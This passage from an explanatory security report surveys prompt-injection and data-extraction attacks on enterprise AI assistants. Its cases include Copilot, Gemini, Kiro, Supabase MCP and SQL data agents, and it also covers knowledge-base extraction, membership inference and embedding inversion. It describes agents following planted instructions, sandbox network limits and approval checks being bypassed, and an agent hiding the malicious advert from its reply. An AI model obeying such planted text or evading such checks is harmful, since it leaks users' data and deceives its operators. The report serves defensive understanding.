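| Scanning of generated documents (CVE-2026-124132) | Copilot saves a file containing a link with the data, and a Microsoft background service follows the link | 11 November 2026 |
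| Code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501) | Copilot runs Python code that sends the data directly to the attacker's server | 17 September 2026 |

The first route closely resembles the end of EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. The browser's list of permitted addresses controls what the browser contacts, but not what a permitted Microsoft service contacts afterwards. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Earlier in 2026, another security company, Varonis, had also used Bing to relay stolen data. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes that attack, which began when the victim clicked a prepared link and ended when Bing's image search fetched an address containing the data. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but evidently left another route through Bing open.

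The second route doesn't depend on what the chat window displays. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to the company's OneDrive or SharePoint storage, where a Microsoft service inspects new files in the background. If a file contains a link, the service may visit it, which sends the data to the attacker. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the conversation had ended, so closing the chat wouldn't have prevented it.

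The third route uses Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can do. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. But TechRadar explains that settings inside the sandbox directed programs to connect through an intermediary, and that code written by Copilot could remove those settings and connect to the internet directly.

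Cato demonstrated each route separately. An attacker could in principle have combined them, but the researchers didn't show all three working together.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so each fix took between four weeks and three and a half months. The EchoLeak fix had taken about four months. Microsoft made the ReLeak fixes on its own servers and says in its advisory that customers don't need to act, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

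Nobody has reported a real theft through ReLeak, and Cato says it knows of no affected customers. Cato's statement is less reassuring than Microsoft's about EchoLeak, because Microsoft runs Copilot and can presumably search its records, while Cato sees much less. A victim would also have noticed little, since the email could remain unread and some of the requests came from Microsoft's own services.

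Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence largely supports it. Copilot rejected the direct instruction, and Microsoft had closed the earlier route for getting data out, but a politely worded email from a stranger still controlled what Copilot did with internal data. Two of the three routes also depended on abilities Copilot had gained since, such as creating files and running code.

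### A calendar event as the way out

EchoLeak and ReLeak sent the data to a server that the attacker had set up. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that required no such server. The Hacker News describes how it worked.

The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini a harmless question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar, including the attacker's description. It then followed the instructions to summarise the victim's private meetings for a certain day and create a new event with the summary in its description. The victim received only a harmless reply.

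Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. The attack would have revealed nothing at companies where new events stayed private. Google has since fixed the flaw.

The three conditions still apply, but the third takes a different form. Gemini wrote to the victim's own calendar, which is a normal task for an assistant, and the data never left Google's service. Restricting outgoing connections, one of the usual defences, would not have helped because there was no suspicious address to block. The attacker could read the data only because he had access to the same calendar.

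Other shared places can serve the same purpose. If the travel assistant could add comments to bookings, and hotels could read those comments, the brochure could include an instruction to write an employee's other travel plans there. The Hacker News also quotes a warning from the security company Praetorian that every field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may let data leak, however well a company secures the chat window. Praetorian showed this with assistants that would not reveal their system prompts in the chat but could be made to write them, encoded, into form fields.

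This makes the third condition hard for a company to check. Besides listing the assistant's internet connections, the company needs to know who can read each place where the assistant can write.

### More permissions, more harm

An assistant usually works with the permissions of the person using it. A planted email can therefore do more damage in the finance director's mailbox than in an intern's, even if the text and model are the same. The damage also depends on what the assistant can do with the information it finds.

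An assistant that can only write answers can still give a false summary. Permiso, a security company, hid text in emails and asked Copilot to summarise them. In Teams, Copilot was more likely to produce a normal-looking summary that included content influenced by the attacker. The Copilot panel in Outlook usually ignored or refused to follow the hidden text, but in some email programs it complied too. Employees have no reason to expect the same assistant to be more cautious in one app than in another.

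Connecting the assistant to other applications increases what an attacker can steal. Varonis showed this with CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot that began with a click on a prepared link. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the researchers could at first extract only what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, the attack could also reach passwords in emails, stored files and appointments.

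CoSnitch included a way to make the attack last. When Copilot summarised a malicious web page, the page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory. According to Varonis, these instructions survived a password change and the end of all login sessions. Microsoft has fixed the flaws.

An assistant that can act can change things that people depend on. The travel assistant might approve a false claim, and the company would have to recover the money. If it deleted the receipts for genuine claims, the company would need a backup to restore them. An agent might also spend money, like the web agents that Choi and colleagues tricked into buying a product.

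Programming assistants often have particularly broad permissions because they read and change files and run programs on the user's computer. One example is Kiro, Amazon's programming environment with a built-in agent. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Mindgard made public in August 2026.

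The attacker prepares a software project and gets a programmer to open it. Text in the project files leads Kiro's agent to read sensitive information from the programmer's computer and write it into Kiro's configuration. Another Kiro feature then acts on the changed configuration and makes a network connection that sends the information to the attacker. Reading a file, editing the configuration and connecting to a server are all ordinary operations in a programming environment, so a check that looks at each one separately could easily miss the theft.

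The programmer had to open the project through its workspace file, instead of opening the folder directly, and then send the agent a message. Any message was enough, even one unrelated to the planted text, and the attack worked whether or not the programmer had marked the workspace as trusted. Mindgard demonstrated the flaw on version 0.7.45 for Windows, and Amazon says it fixed the problem in its 15 January update, shortly after receiving the report. Mindgard had earlier found that project files could make Kiro send out local data through a Markdown image, so the configuration route was a second way to do this.

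A separate flaw in Kiro, CVE-2026-10591, let an attacker run commands on the programmer's computer. Hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent rewrite the configuration file for its MCP servers. That file can specify programs for Kiro to start, so an agent that can edit it may be able to run any program. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Amazon fixed it in June 2026.

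An attacker who can run code no longer needs the model to follow an instruction for each step, because a program does what its code specifies, with all the rights of the account that runs it. In Chang and colleagues' email test, a script of this kind sent out an SSH key.

The Hacker News' January report also covers a flaw in Cursor, another programming tool, that let attackers get around the programmer's approval. Planted instructions could change settings that other programs on the computer rely on. If the programmer then approved a familiar, harmless-looking command, the altered settings would make that command run the attacker's code.

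## What changes when the model can query tables and logs?

Document search can't answer "How much did we spend on hotels in Lisbon last quarter?" if no document contains the total. Someone has to add up the rows in a table of expense claims. Companies keep such tables in the data lake or in a data warehouse, a database built for analysis, and many now let employees query them in ordinary language.

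The usual method is text-to-SQL. Software gives the model the question and the schema, a list of the tables and their columns. The model writes an SQL query, the database runs it, and the software puts the resulting rows into the context so that the model can write an answer. For the Lisbon question, the query might be:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM claims
WHERE city = 'Lisbon' AND quarter = '2026-Q3'
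```

When the model queries a database, a planted text doesn't have to resemble the question to be retrieved. The database returns every row that meets the query's conditions, so if an employee asks for this week's support tickets, a ticket filed this week is returned whatever text it contains. The attacker doesn't need the optimised openings that Chang and colleagues developed. But many queries return only totals, in which case the text in the rows never reaches the model. The Lisbon query, for example, would return a single number even if every claim had a hostile note attached.

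The model's output also becomes a command. A retriever only reads from its index, but an SQL statement can change or delete records, and the database runs any valid statement that the account's permissions allow.

### A model call for every row

Some warehouses also let a query call a language model as a function, such as AI.GENERATE_TEXT in Google's BigQuery. An analyst can write one query that makes the model process a table row by row, for example to label each of 50,000 support tickets as urgent or routine. The attacker doesn't need a retrieval step to pick out the malicious text, because the function reads every row the query selects.

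If each call to the model receives only one row, instructions in a ticket can change that ticket's label but not the others. The damage can spread later if the output goes into a new column that another assistant reads, because the attacker's words are then in a field filled in by the company's own software. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a BigQuery assistant but bypassed the function that makes these calls and gave it the hostile text directly, so the results don't measure this risk.

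### When a question becomes a harmful query

A user can get the model to write a query the developer never intended. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) named this prompt-to-SQL injection and tested it on a small job-listing site with a chatbot. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a software library that connects models to databases. One version could run a single query per question, and the other, an agent, could run several. Both used a database account that could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard. The researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times.

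A chatbot using LangChain's standard prompt deleted a table, changed another user's phone number or listed the whole user table every time someone asked it to. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model translates a plain request into a query.

The researchers then added a rule that the model must only read data. The model refused a simple request to ignore the rule, but it deleted the table when the request included a made-up record of the same command succeeding. Another rule limited each user to their own data, but the attacker got around it by claiming to be another user. Both attacks worked in every run.

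The last two attacks used text stored in a job advertisement. In one, the advertisement contained an instruction to answer that there were no jobs. This worked every time on the single-query version of the chatbot and 60% of the time on the agent. In the other, when a visitor asked an ordinary question about job descriptions, the stored text led the agent to replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The agent then answered the visitor's question and left the malicious advertisement out of its answer.

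Most of the seven models in the study were about equally vulnerable. GPT-4 resisted only the email attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but revealed the attack in their answers or repeated the update endlessly.

Prepared statements don't help here, because the model writes the whole command and the harmful result is valid SQL. Escaping dangerous characters doesn't neutralise hostile text in the rows either, as *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) notes.

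### Newer models and commercial assistants

The models of 2023 are long outdated, but later ones still have the weakness. Wang and colleagues studied data agents, which plan an analysis, run queries and code, and write a report. They prepared 25 attacks for each of 14 techniques and tried them on four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. They also ran DB-GPT, one of the open-source agents, with several different models. The work came to 3,075 tests, with those on the commercial services in May 2026. These are some of the success rates:

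| Attack | DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in a cell or column comment | 44% | 48% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Planted claim of wider access rights | 0% | 16% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| False rule in a document that contradicts the database | 12% | 12% | 8% | 80% | 84% |
| Forged policy document | 44% | 28% | 28% | 80% | 88% |
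| Request that causes one very costly query | 8% | 12% | 24% | 24% | 12% |
| Request that causes endless side investigations | 20% | 32% | 0% | 76% | 16% |

Planted SQL succeeded 24% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2, DB-GPT's original model in the study, so switching to Claude or GPT-5.2 made this attack more successful. However, each percentage is based on only 25 attempts, and in the first two rows any unauthorised effect counted as a success, even if it affected only a single answer.

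Databricks blocked nearly every attempt to take control of the agent, often citing the policy it had to follow. In May, Snowflake (2026), which sells a competing data warehouse, announced prompt injection protection for its own data assistants, but an administrator has to turn it on.

False evidence worked far better on the commercial services. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a column comment contains an instruction to use revenue figures as stored, but a planted file contains one to multiply them by 1.5. The agent follows the file and reports an inflated total. A finance director might find this kind of knowledge poisoning harder to question than a false sentence, because the total comes with a real query and real data.

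Attacks on availability don't require false information. A query that compares each of 30 million customers with every other one has to process about 450 trillion pairs, and a model may write it without checking the size of the table. In one test on the open-source agent LAMBDA, a query that combined two tables of 13.8 million rows left the agent unresponsive for 30 minutes.

### A support ticket read with a developer's rights

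Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets AI agents use them. In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis showed how an attacker could steal data from such a database by filing a support ticket.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the three accounts involved. A customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. Support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. A developer's coding agent, Cursor, used a much more powerful account, service_role. That account was exempt from row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each account may read or change.

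The attacker's ticket contained instructions for the agent. When the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent could read a private table of access tokens and add the tokens to the attacker's ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read them by opening the ticket. Every step stayed within the agent's permissions, so the database didn't block any of them.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that this one server provided all three conditions for data theft. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting that would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket.

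Supabase's September reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), states that no customer had reported a leak through the server and denies that the server bypasses row-level security. The dispute is partly about wording, because the rules remained active but didn't restrict the demonstration's account, which Supabase concedes had higher privileges.

Supabase had put warnings around query results telling the model not to follow commands in them, and had experimented with classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to a production database, which holds real customer data. Following this advice would have protected the tokens, but Supabase notes that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database. Supabase has since begun hosting the server itself and recommends reading its security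 advice before setup.

### Instructions sent to a log

An attacker can write to many logs without filing a ticket or having an account. For example, web requests normally include a User-Agent field that identifies the browser. The sender can put any text in this field, and servers commonly log it.

*The Trifecta* (2025) describes how the security company Tenable sent such a request to a test program on Google Cloud. The field went into the log with the rest of the request. A researcher playing the victim then asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud administrators, to explain the log entry, and the explanation included the attacker's phishing link. The planted text began with characters that closed the log field, so the rest appeared to be outside the entry, much like the forged emails that Choi and colleagues later tested. The victim could see the full text only by expanding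 the prompt details.

Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link but judged a more serious attack possible. The assistant could look up a company's cloud resources or faulty access settings, which it had permission to query, and put them into a link. An attacker could also send the same text to many public services and wait for an administrator to ask about a log.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity. Google received the report in December 2024 and had fixed the flaw by March 2025. Log summaries now show links as plain text with the full address, so an administrator can see where a link leads. This fix changes only the display, so planted text could still distort the summary.

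Other companies' monitoring tools have had similar problems. CSO Online's *Zero‑click Grafana AI attack can enable enterprise data exfiltration* (2026) reports that a flaw in Grafana's AI-powered dashboards could leak operational logs, financial metrics and customer data. Grafana reportedly released a fix.

### A shared canvas with hidden instructions

Hostile instructions can also come with the assistant itself. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) describes an attack through BigQuery's canvas, a shareable workspace that includes a Gemini assistant.

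The attacker creates an attractive canvas and gives its assistant hidden instructions to ignore the user's request and query a particular table in the victim's project. He attaches a harmless data source of his own, because the assistant may produce an error without one. When he shares the canvas with the victim, who is in another organisation and has access to the table, the victim sees only the harmless source.

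When the victim sends any message, even a greeting, the assistant queries the table with the victim's access and puts the data into the canvas session. Even if the victim notices and leaves without saving, the attacker can press "save" in his own session at the same time. He gets an error message that the save failed, but the server has stored the new version, and he can read the victim's data after refreshing the page.

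The attacker needs the exact name of the victim's table, which a former employee or contractor might know. Tenable rated the attack high severity and reported it in December 2025. Google paid a reward in January and planned a fix for 6 March, but on 18 March it told Tenable that it had added a warning for users. A warning seems a weak remedy because a victim can trigger the attack by typing "hello".

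Google had already fixed a flaw that allowed a similar attack. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration through Conversational Analytics* (2025) describes a malicious agent in Looker Studio, Google's reporting tool, that read a victim's tables and sent the data out in an image URL.

### The same ticket under two accounts

The rights of the database account largely determine how much damage a planted row can do. Suppose a company stores support tickets in this table, and Carla is the attacker:

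| Ticket | Customer | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | My refund hasn't arrived. My account number is 4417. |
| 2 | Ben | Please send my order to 8 Mill Lane. |
| 3 | Carla | My parcel is late. (Then come instructions for AI assistants to copy every message into ticket 3.) |

In the worst case, the model follows any instruction it reads. The customer chatbot uses a read-only account limited to the logged-in customer's rows. If Ana asks about her refund, the database returns only row 1, and the model never receives the injected instructions. If Carla asks about her parcel, the model receives them and requests every message, but the database returns only row 3, so Carla learns nothing new. The database also rejects the model's attempt to change the ticket.

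Now an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise the latest tickets, and this assistant uses an administrator's account. The database returns all three rows, and the model copies the messages into ticket 3. Carla opens her ticket and finds Ana's account number and Ben's address. If she had written an instruction to delete the table, the database would have carried that out too.

Support staff need to read everyone's tickets, so the company can't give their assistant the narrow account. A read-only account with access to all rows would prevent the copying, but Ana's and Ben's messages would still be in the model's context. If the chat window loads images, the model could send those messages out in an image address, as in EchoLeak. Supabase also considers prompt injection the main concern, even in read-only mode.

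Companies often give up the protection of narrow accounts without meaning to. Wang and colleagues note that many data agents connect through one shared account, which can read far more than most users are allowed to. The database then can't identify the user behind a query. Pedro and colleagues built a program that restores per-user limits by rewriting the model's query. It replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that selects only the current user's rows, so a request for everyone's email address returns only that user's address. The rewriting took under two milliseconds on average.

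A read-only setting in the connecting software may also fail. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL databases that allowed arbitrary SQL statements, even though the server was supposed to be read-only. A limit on the database account would still apply despite such a flaw.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a design for data analysis in which the model writes the query but never receives the rows. Ordinary software displays the results or draws the chart, so instructions in the database can't influence any model. The drawback is that the model can't use the results to decide what to query next.

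None of these limits fully protects data that users may see only as totals. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an analyst cannot open individual tax records but can ask for totals. He asks for the total tax for all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. The difference is that person's tax bill. When the researchers tried similar sequences of permitted queries, they obtained protected information in 12% of attempts on BigQuery and in none on Databricks.

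## Can someone read the knowledge base by asking questions or stealing the index?

Confidential documents can leak through ordinary questions. The analyst who worked out one taxpayer's bill from two totals asked only questions he was allowed to ask and planted nothing. Someone who steals the vector index may not need to ask any questions.

### Files that nobody could find before

The account that copies a company's files into the data lake can often read all of them. If the ingestion software doesn't store who may open each file, the assistant searches the whole vector index for every user. This is another confused deputy problem, but it involves no attacker. For example, an intern who asks which offices will close next year may get an answer from board minutes that he could not have opened himself.

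The retriever can check the user's permissions, but those permissions may be too broad. For example, a personnel manager might share a folder of draft redundancy plans through a link that works for the whole company. Nobody opens it because nobody knows the link or the file names. Once the assistant has indexed the folder, an employee who asks whether her team's jobs are safe can get an answer from it. If a company has 200,000 files and shares 1% of them this way, 2,000 files become easy to find when it switches on the assistant.

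Even a check on each file may miss some leaks. Some systems store knowledge as a graph, and a search moves from one record to related ones. A record the employee is allowed to read can then lead to one he isn't. Xu and colleagues list a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permissions at every step.

A question about nothing confidential can still expose confidential data. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which somebody asks a medical AI assistant about common side effects of radiation therapy and the answer includes details from a patient's file. Such leaks are hard to count because the logs show an ordinary question and the user may not realise that the answer contains confidential information.

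### Asking the model to copy its context

An outsider who can question an assistant may want to copy the collection behind it, perhaps because a publisher or consultancy charges for access. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this took little effort at the time. Many systems put the retrieved passages before the user's question, so the researchers asked the model to copy out everything before their question. The rest of the question determined which passages the retriever selected.

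One study tested whether ten open models would copy out their context on request, using a collection of 1,165 Wikipedia articles recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. The models tended to comply, and the best large ones copied more accurately than the best small ones. Instruction training also made a model far more likely to comply.

The researchers then tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build by uploading their own files. These refused the simple request but complied when asked to run their search tool and show the full result. The team picked 25 custom GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine, and had each one suggest questions about its subject. All 25 revealed text from their files, 17 at the first attempt and the rest at the second. Requests yielded an average of about 750 words each.

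The share of a collection that leaks depends heavily on its size. With 100 questions, Qi and colleagues recovered about 42% of the 77,000-word first Harry Potter book. With another 100, they recovered only 3% of a 1.57-million-word Wikipedia collection, but that was more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the book. The model may also have known the book from its training, which would make it easier to reproduce.

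### Copying a collection with ordinary questions

Requests to copy the context are easy to recognise. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Silent Leaks* that a combination of input filters completely blocked three earlier attacks of this kind. Their own attack, IKEA, got past the same filters because it asks questions that a normal user might ask.

IKEA starts from the general subject of the collection, such as health care. A language model lists related keywords and writes a question about each. If the assistant refuses to answer or gives an unrelated reply, the program then avoids similar keywords. If the reply is useful, the program looks for a new keyword that is close to the reply but far from the question it just asked. This moves the search towards neighbouring documents it has not yet reached.

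With 256 questions and the filters switched on, IKEA achieved an "extraction efficiency" of 0.88 on a dataset of medical consultations. This measure is the number of different documents extracted divided by the largest number that the questions could have retrieved. It is not the share of the collection extracted, although the paper's introduction refers to extracting over 91% of text chunks. If the model receives four passages per question, as in one of the paper's experiments, the maximum is 1,024. An efficiency of 0.88 would then mean around 900 documents, or 0.8% of the dataset's roughly 112,000 entries.

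IKEA also collects facts more than wording, since the assistant answers in its own words. To test how useful these facts were, Wang and colleagues used the answers to 512 questions to build a copy of a system about Pokémon. The copy answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the original scored 92% in a similar test.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, plan the questions more systematically. Their program, RAGCRAWLER, builds a graph of the things mentioned in the answers and the connections between them, then looks for gaps. For example, if a software company's support assistant has explained how to fix login and copying problems but has only described a storage problem, RAGCRAWLER would ask how to fix the storage problem.

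The researchers took 1,000 documents from each of four collections and let the system retrieve ten passages per question. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the system's language model:

| Collection | IKEA, share retrieved after 1,000 questions | RAGCRAWLER, share retrieved after 1,000 questions | Questions RAGCRAWLER needed for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 16.1% | 49.4% | 4,040 |
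| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 51.3% | 66.1% | 1,163 |
| NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition) | 50.3% | 79.7% | 595 |
| Healthcare (patients' questions and answers) | 68.7% | 80.7% | 568 |

RAGCRAWLER reached an average of 66.8% of the documents across four language models, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief, an older attack that asks for verbatim text. RAG-Thief got nothing from GPT-4o-mini, which has built-in safeguards, but RAGCRAWLER still reached 46.5% to 79.9% of the documents. At a commercial price of $20 per 1,000 requests, which the researchers cite, reaching 70% of these collections would cost $11 to $81.

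These shares overstate what the attacker learns because they include every document the retriever passes to the model, even if the answer reveals little of it. When Yao and colleagues built substitute systems from the answers, those systems could respond to only 38% to 53% of the test questions.

A collection of 1,000 documents is also tiny. In this set-up, each question can expose at most ten new documents, so reaching 70% of the full TREC-COVID collection of 171,000 would take at least 12,000 questions, even if every one retrieved ten new documents. A company could notice that many questions from one account, but it would struggle to recognise the attack from the questions themselves. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of questions, set to wrongly flag 1% of normal users. It caught two older attacks every time, but caught IKEA only 3% of the time.

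### Why the percentages don't line up

Xu and colleagues call the measures of leakage "incommensurable", because studies report results in units that can't be converted into one another. IKEA's results are an example. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested IKEA and five other attacks with 200 questions each under the same conditions. Its main measure, like the extraction efficiency in *Silent Leaks*, divides by the largest number of passages that the questions could have retrieved. IKEA scored between 7% and 30% with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, compared with 58% to 87% in the tests without filters in IKEA's original paper. One likely reason for the gap is that *LeakDojo* looks for the wording of the stored passages in the answers, and IKEA's answers are paraphrases.

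In *LeakDojo*, the ranking of attacks depends on the model. Pirates of the RAG, which combines keywords from earlier answers with an instruction to copy, scored 88.3% on the Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% with GPT-5.1. It scored only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, where RAG-Thief did best with 64.4%. A company therefore can't infer from a test on one model how much another would reveal.

Zhang and colleagues found that leakage roughly equals how much new material the questions retrieve multiplied by how often the model obeys the instruction to copy it. In one test on the Enron emails, the questions retrieved 87.4% of the possible maximum, and Gemini 3 Flash copied text in response to 88.5% of the questions. The product is 77%, and the measured leakage was 72.3%. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more, so a company that switches to a more capable model may increase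 the risk even if the collection stays the same.

A fair comparison between attacks needs the same collection, the same number of questions and the same number of passages retrieved per question. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) standardises such settings and finds that the format of the stored knowledge also affects how much leaks. To compare results across studies, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of the collection recovered and the number of questions it took. Even then, the size of the collection matters, because recovering 70% of 1,000 documents is very different from recovering 70% of a company's whole archive.

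### Is this person's record in the collection?

Sometimes the mere presence of a document in a knowledge base is confidential. Suppose an employer has a copy of a medical letter about an employee and suspects that she is a patient at an addiction clinic. If he can show that the clinic's assistant has the same letter in its collection, he knows that she is a patient there. Determining whether a document is in a collection is called membership inference.

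Early methods asked the assistant whether a given text was in its context, a question that a filter can easily spot. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks about the text's contents instead. In the clinic example, a language model would read the letter and write 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it, such as whether the patient changed her medication in March. Each question would begin with a short description of the letter so that the retriever finds it. Another model would read the letter and supply the correct answers.

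The employer puts the questions to the assistant and calculates a score:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{I}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbb{I}[r_i = \text{unknown}]\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $r_i$ is the assistant's answer to question $i$, and $g_i$ is the correct answer. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one adds nothing, and "I don't know" subtracts $\lambda$ points because it suggests that the assistant doesn't have the letter.

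Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the clinic has the letter, the assistant might get 27 answers right, get one wrong and not know two, for a score of (27 − 1) / 30, or about 0.87. If the clinic doesn't have it, the assistant might get nine right, get six wrong and not know 15, for a score of (9 − 7.5) / 30, or 0.05. To set the cutoff between high and low scores, the employer runs the same test with similar letters that he knows the clinic doesn't have.

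Naseh and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of medical and scientific texts, each with 1,000 documents in the collection and 1,000 outside it. Across four language models, the method correctly classified between 84% and 96% of the documents as inside or outside the collection. Two detectors flagged only 1.2% and 5% of its questions, and testing one document cost less than two cents.

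An accuracy of 90% can still produce mostly false suspicions. Suppose the employer tests letters about 10,000 people, 100 of whom are patients at the clinic. If the test recognises 90% of the patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it names 90 people who are patients and 990 who are not. When the researchers limited the method to wrongly flagging 1% of outside documents, it recognised between 26% and 91% of the documents in the collection, depending on the model and dataset. In the example, that would still mean 99 false suspicions for 26 to 91 correct ones.

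The method works best on documents long and specific enough to supply 30 distinctive questions, so a two-line note or a standard form would be a poor target. The retriever must find the document, and the model must be unable to answer without it. False positives arose when the collection contained a similar document or the model knew the answers from training. The researchers removed near-duplicates of the outside documents before testing, but a real archive may hold several versions of the same letter, making the result less certain.

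People described in the documents can also use membership inference. Xu and colleagues list S-RAG, which lets users check whether a system has taken in their personal data.

### Vector databases open to the internet

Someone with direct access to the vector index doesn't need to question the assistant. Some organisations connect the database that holds the index to the internet without requiring a login. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes searches for several vector databases, including Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus. One exposed system let anyone search documents about uranium mining.

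UpGuard, a security company, examined exposed installations of Chroma, another vector database. Operators can configure Chroma to run without a login. Strangers can then read and change the data in an exposed installation, so they could plant false passages directly. Exposed Chroma databases were much less common than exposed databases of older kinds, but their number was growing.

Sometimes a database is exposed by its default settings rather than by an operator's mistake. Before versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, Milvus by default opened a network port that let anyone who could reach it use its programming interface without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

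Someone who steals the index may find readable text straight away. Vector databases often store the original text next to its embedding, according to NHIMG's *Vector database exposure is turning AI data stores into breach paths*, which summarises an analysis by Orca Security.

### Turning embeddings back into text

A stolen index can reveal a company's texts even if it holds only their embeddings, which look like meaningless numbers. An embedding has to preserve much of a text's meaning for the search to work. A thief who can use the same embedding model can guess a text, embed the guess and check how close the result is to a stolen embedding. Reconstructing a text this way is called embedding inversion.

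Vec2Text, a method from 2023, automates the guessing. One model looks at the stolen embedding $e$ and writes a first guess $x_0$. A second model, the corrector $C$, then improves it repeatedly:

$$x_{t+1} = C\big(e,\; x_t,\; E(x_t)\big)$$

In each round, the corrector takes the stolen embedding, the current guess and its embedding, and rewords the guess to bring the two embeddings closer. According to *ctELM* (2026), enough rounds can accurately recover short texts from their embeddings alone.

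Disguising the embeddings may not protect them. Some researchers proposed multiplying every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that a thief can easily undo this. If the embedding is (3, 4) and the secret number is 7, the thief finds (21, 28). Dividing each vector by its length (5 and 35) gives the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), which is what cosine similarity uses.

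In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one short sentence. The attack worked best on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, where it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing.

Passages in a real index are usually much longer, and exact recovery probably becomes rarer with length. But counting only exact matches understates the danger, because a reconstruction with one wrong word may still reveal a name and a diagnosis. Elaasar and Lopes caution that their figures describe one attack on selected data and don't measure how often sensitive details leak. The 47.4% also isn't comparable to RAGCRAWLER's 66.8%, which counts documents that reached the model, not texts the attacker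 could reproduce.

The thief also needs to know something about the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the main methods and finds that all of them require either access to the model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. ALGEN (2025) trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a small leaked sample to learn how to convert the victim's embeddings into that model's format. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked sample. A language model proposes sentences, the attacker sends them to the victim's embedding model, and Zero2Text uses the returned embeddings to improve its conversion and choose which sentences to try next.

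If the company uses a commercial embedding service, a thief can easily get access to the embedding model by opening an account with the same provider. A private model gives more protection, but not complete protection. Mu and colleagues describe an attack designed for thieves who can neither query the victim's model nor obtain many texts paired with their embeddings.

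## What can an attacker do through the serving interface?

An attacker who gets in through the serving interface may be able to change an assistant's answers as well as read the company's documents. Stealing a copy of the vector index exposes the documents but doesn't change the answers. At the consulting firm McKinsey, a flaw in an ordinary programming interface exposed an assistant's conversations, documents and instructions.

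### The McKinsey case

McKinsey built its internal assistant, Lilli, for more than 43,000 employees, who send it over 500,000 prompts a month. According to The Stack, which interviewed a McKinsey executive in early 2025, Lilli searches by embedding and by keyword, reranks the results, checks their relevance and cites its sources. The attack of February 2026 bypassed this entire process.

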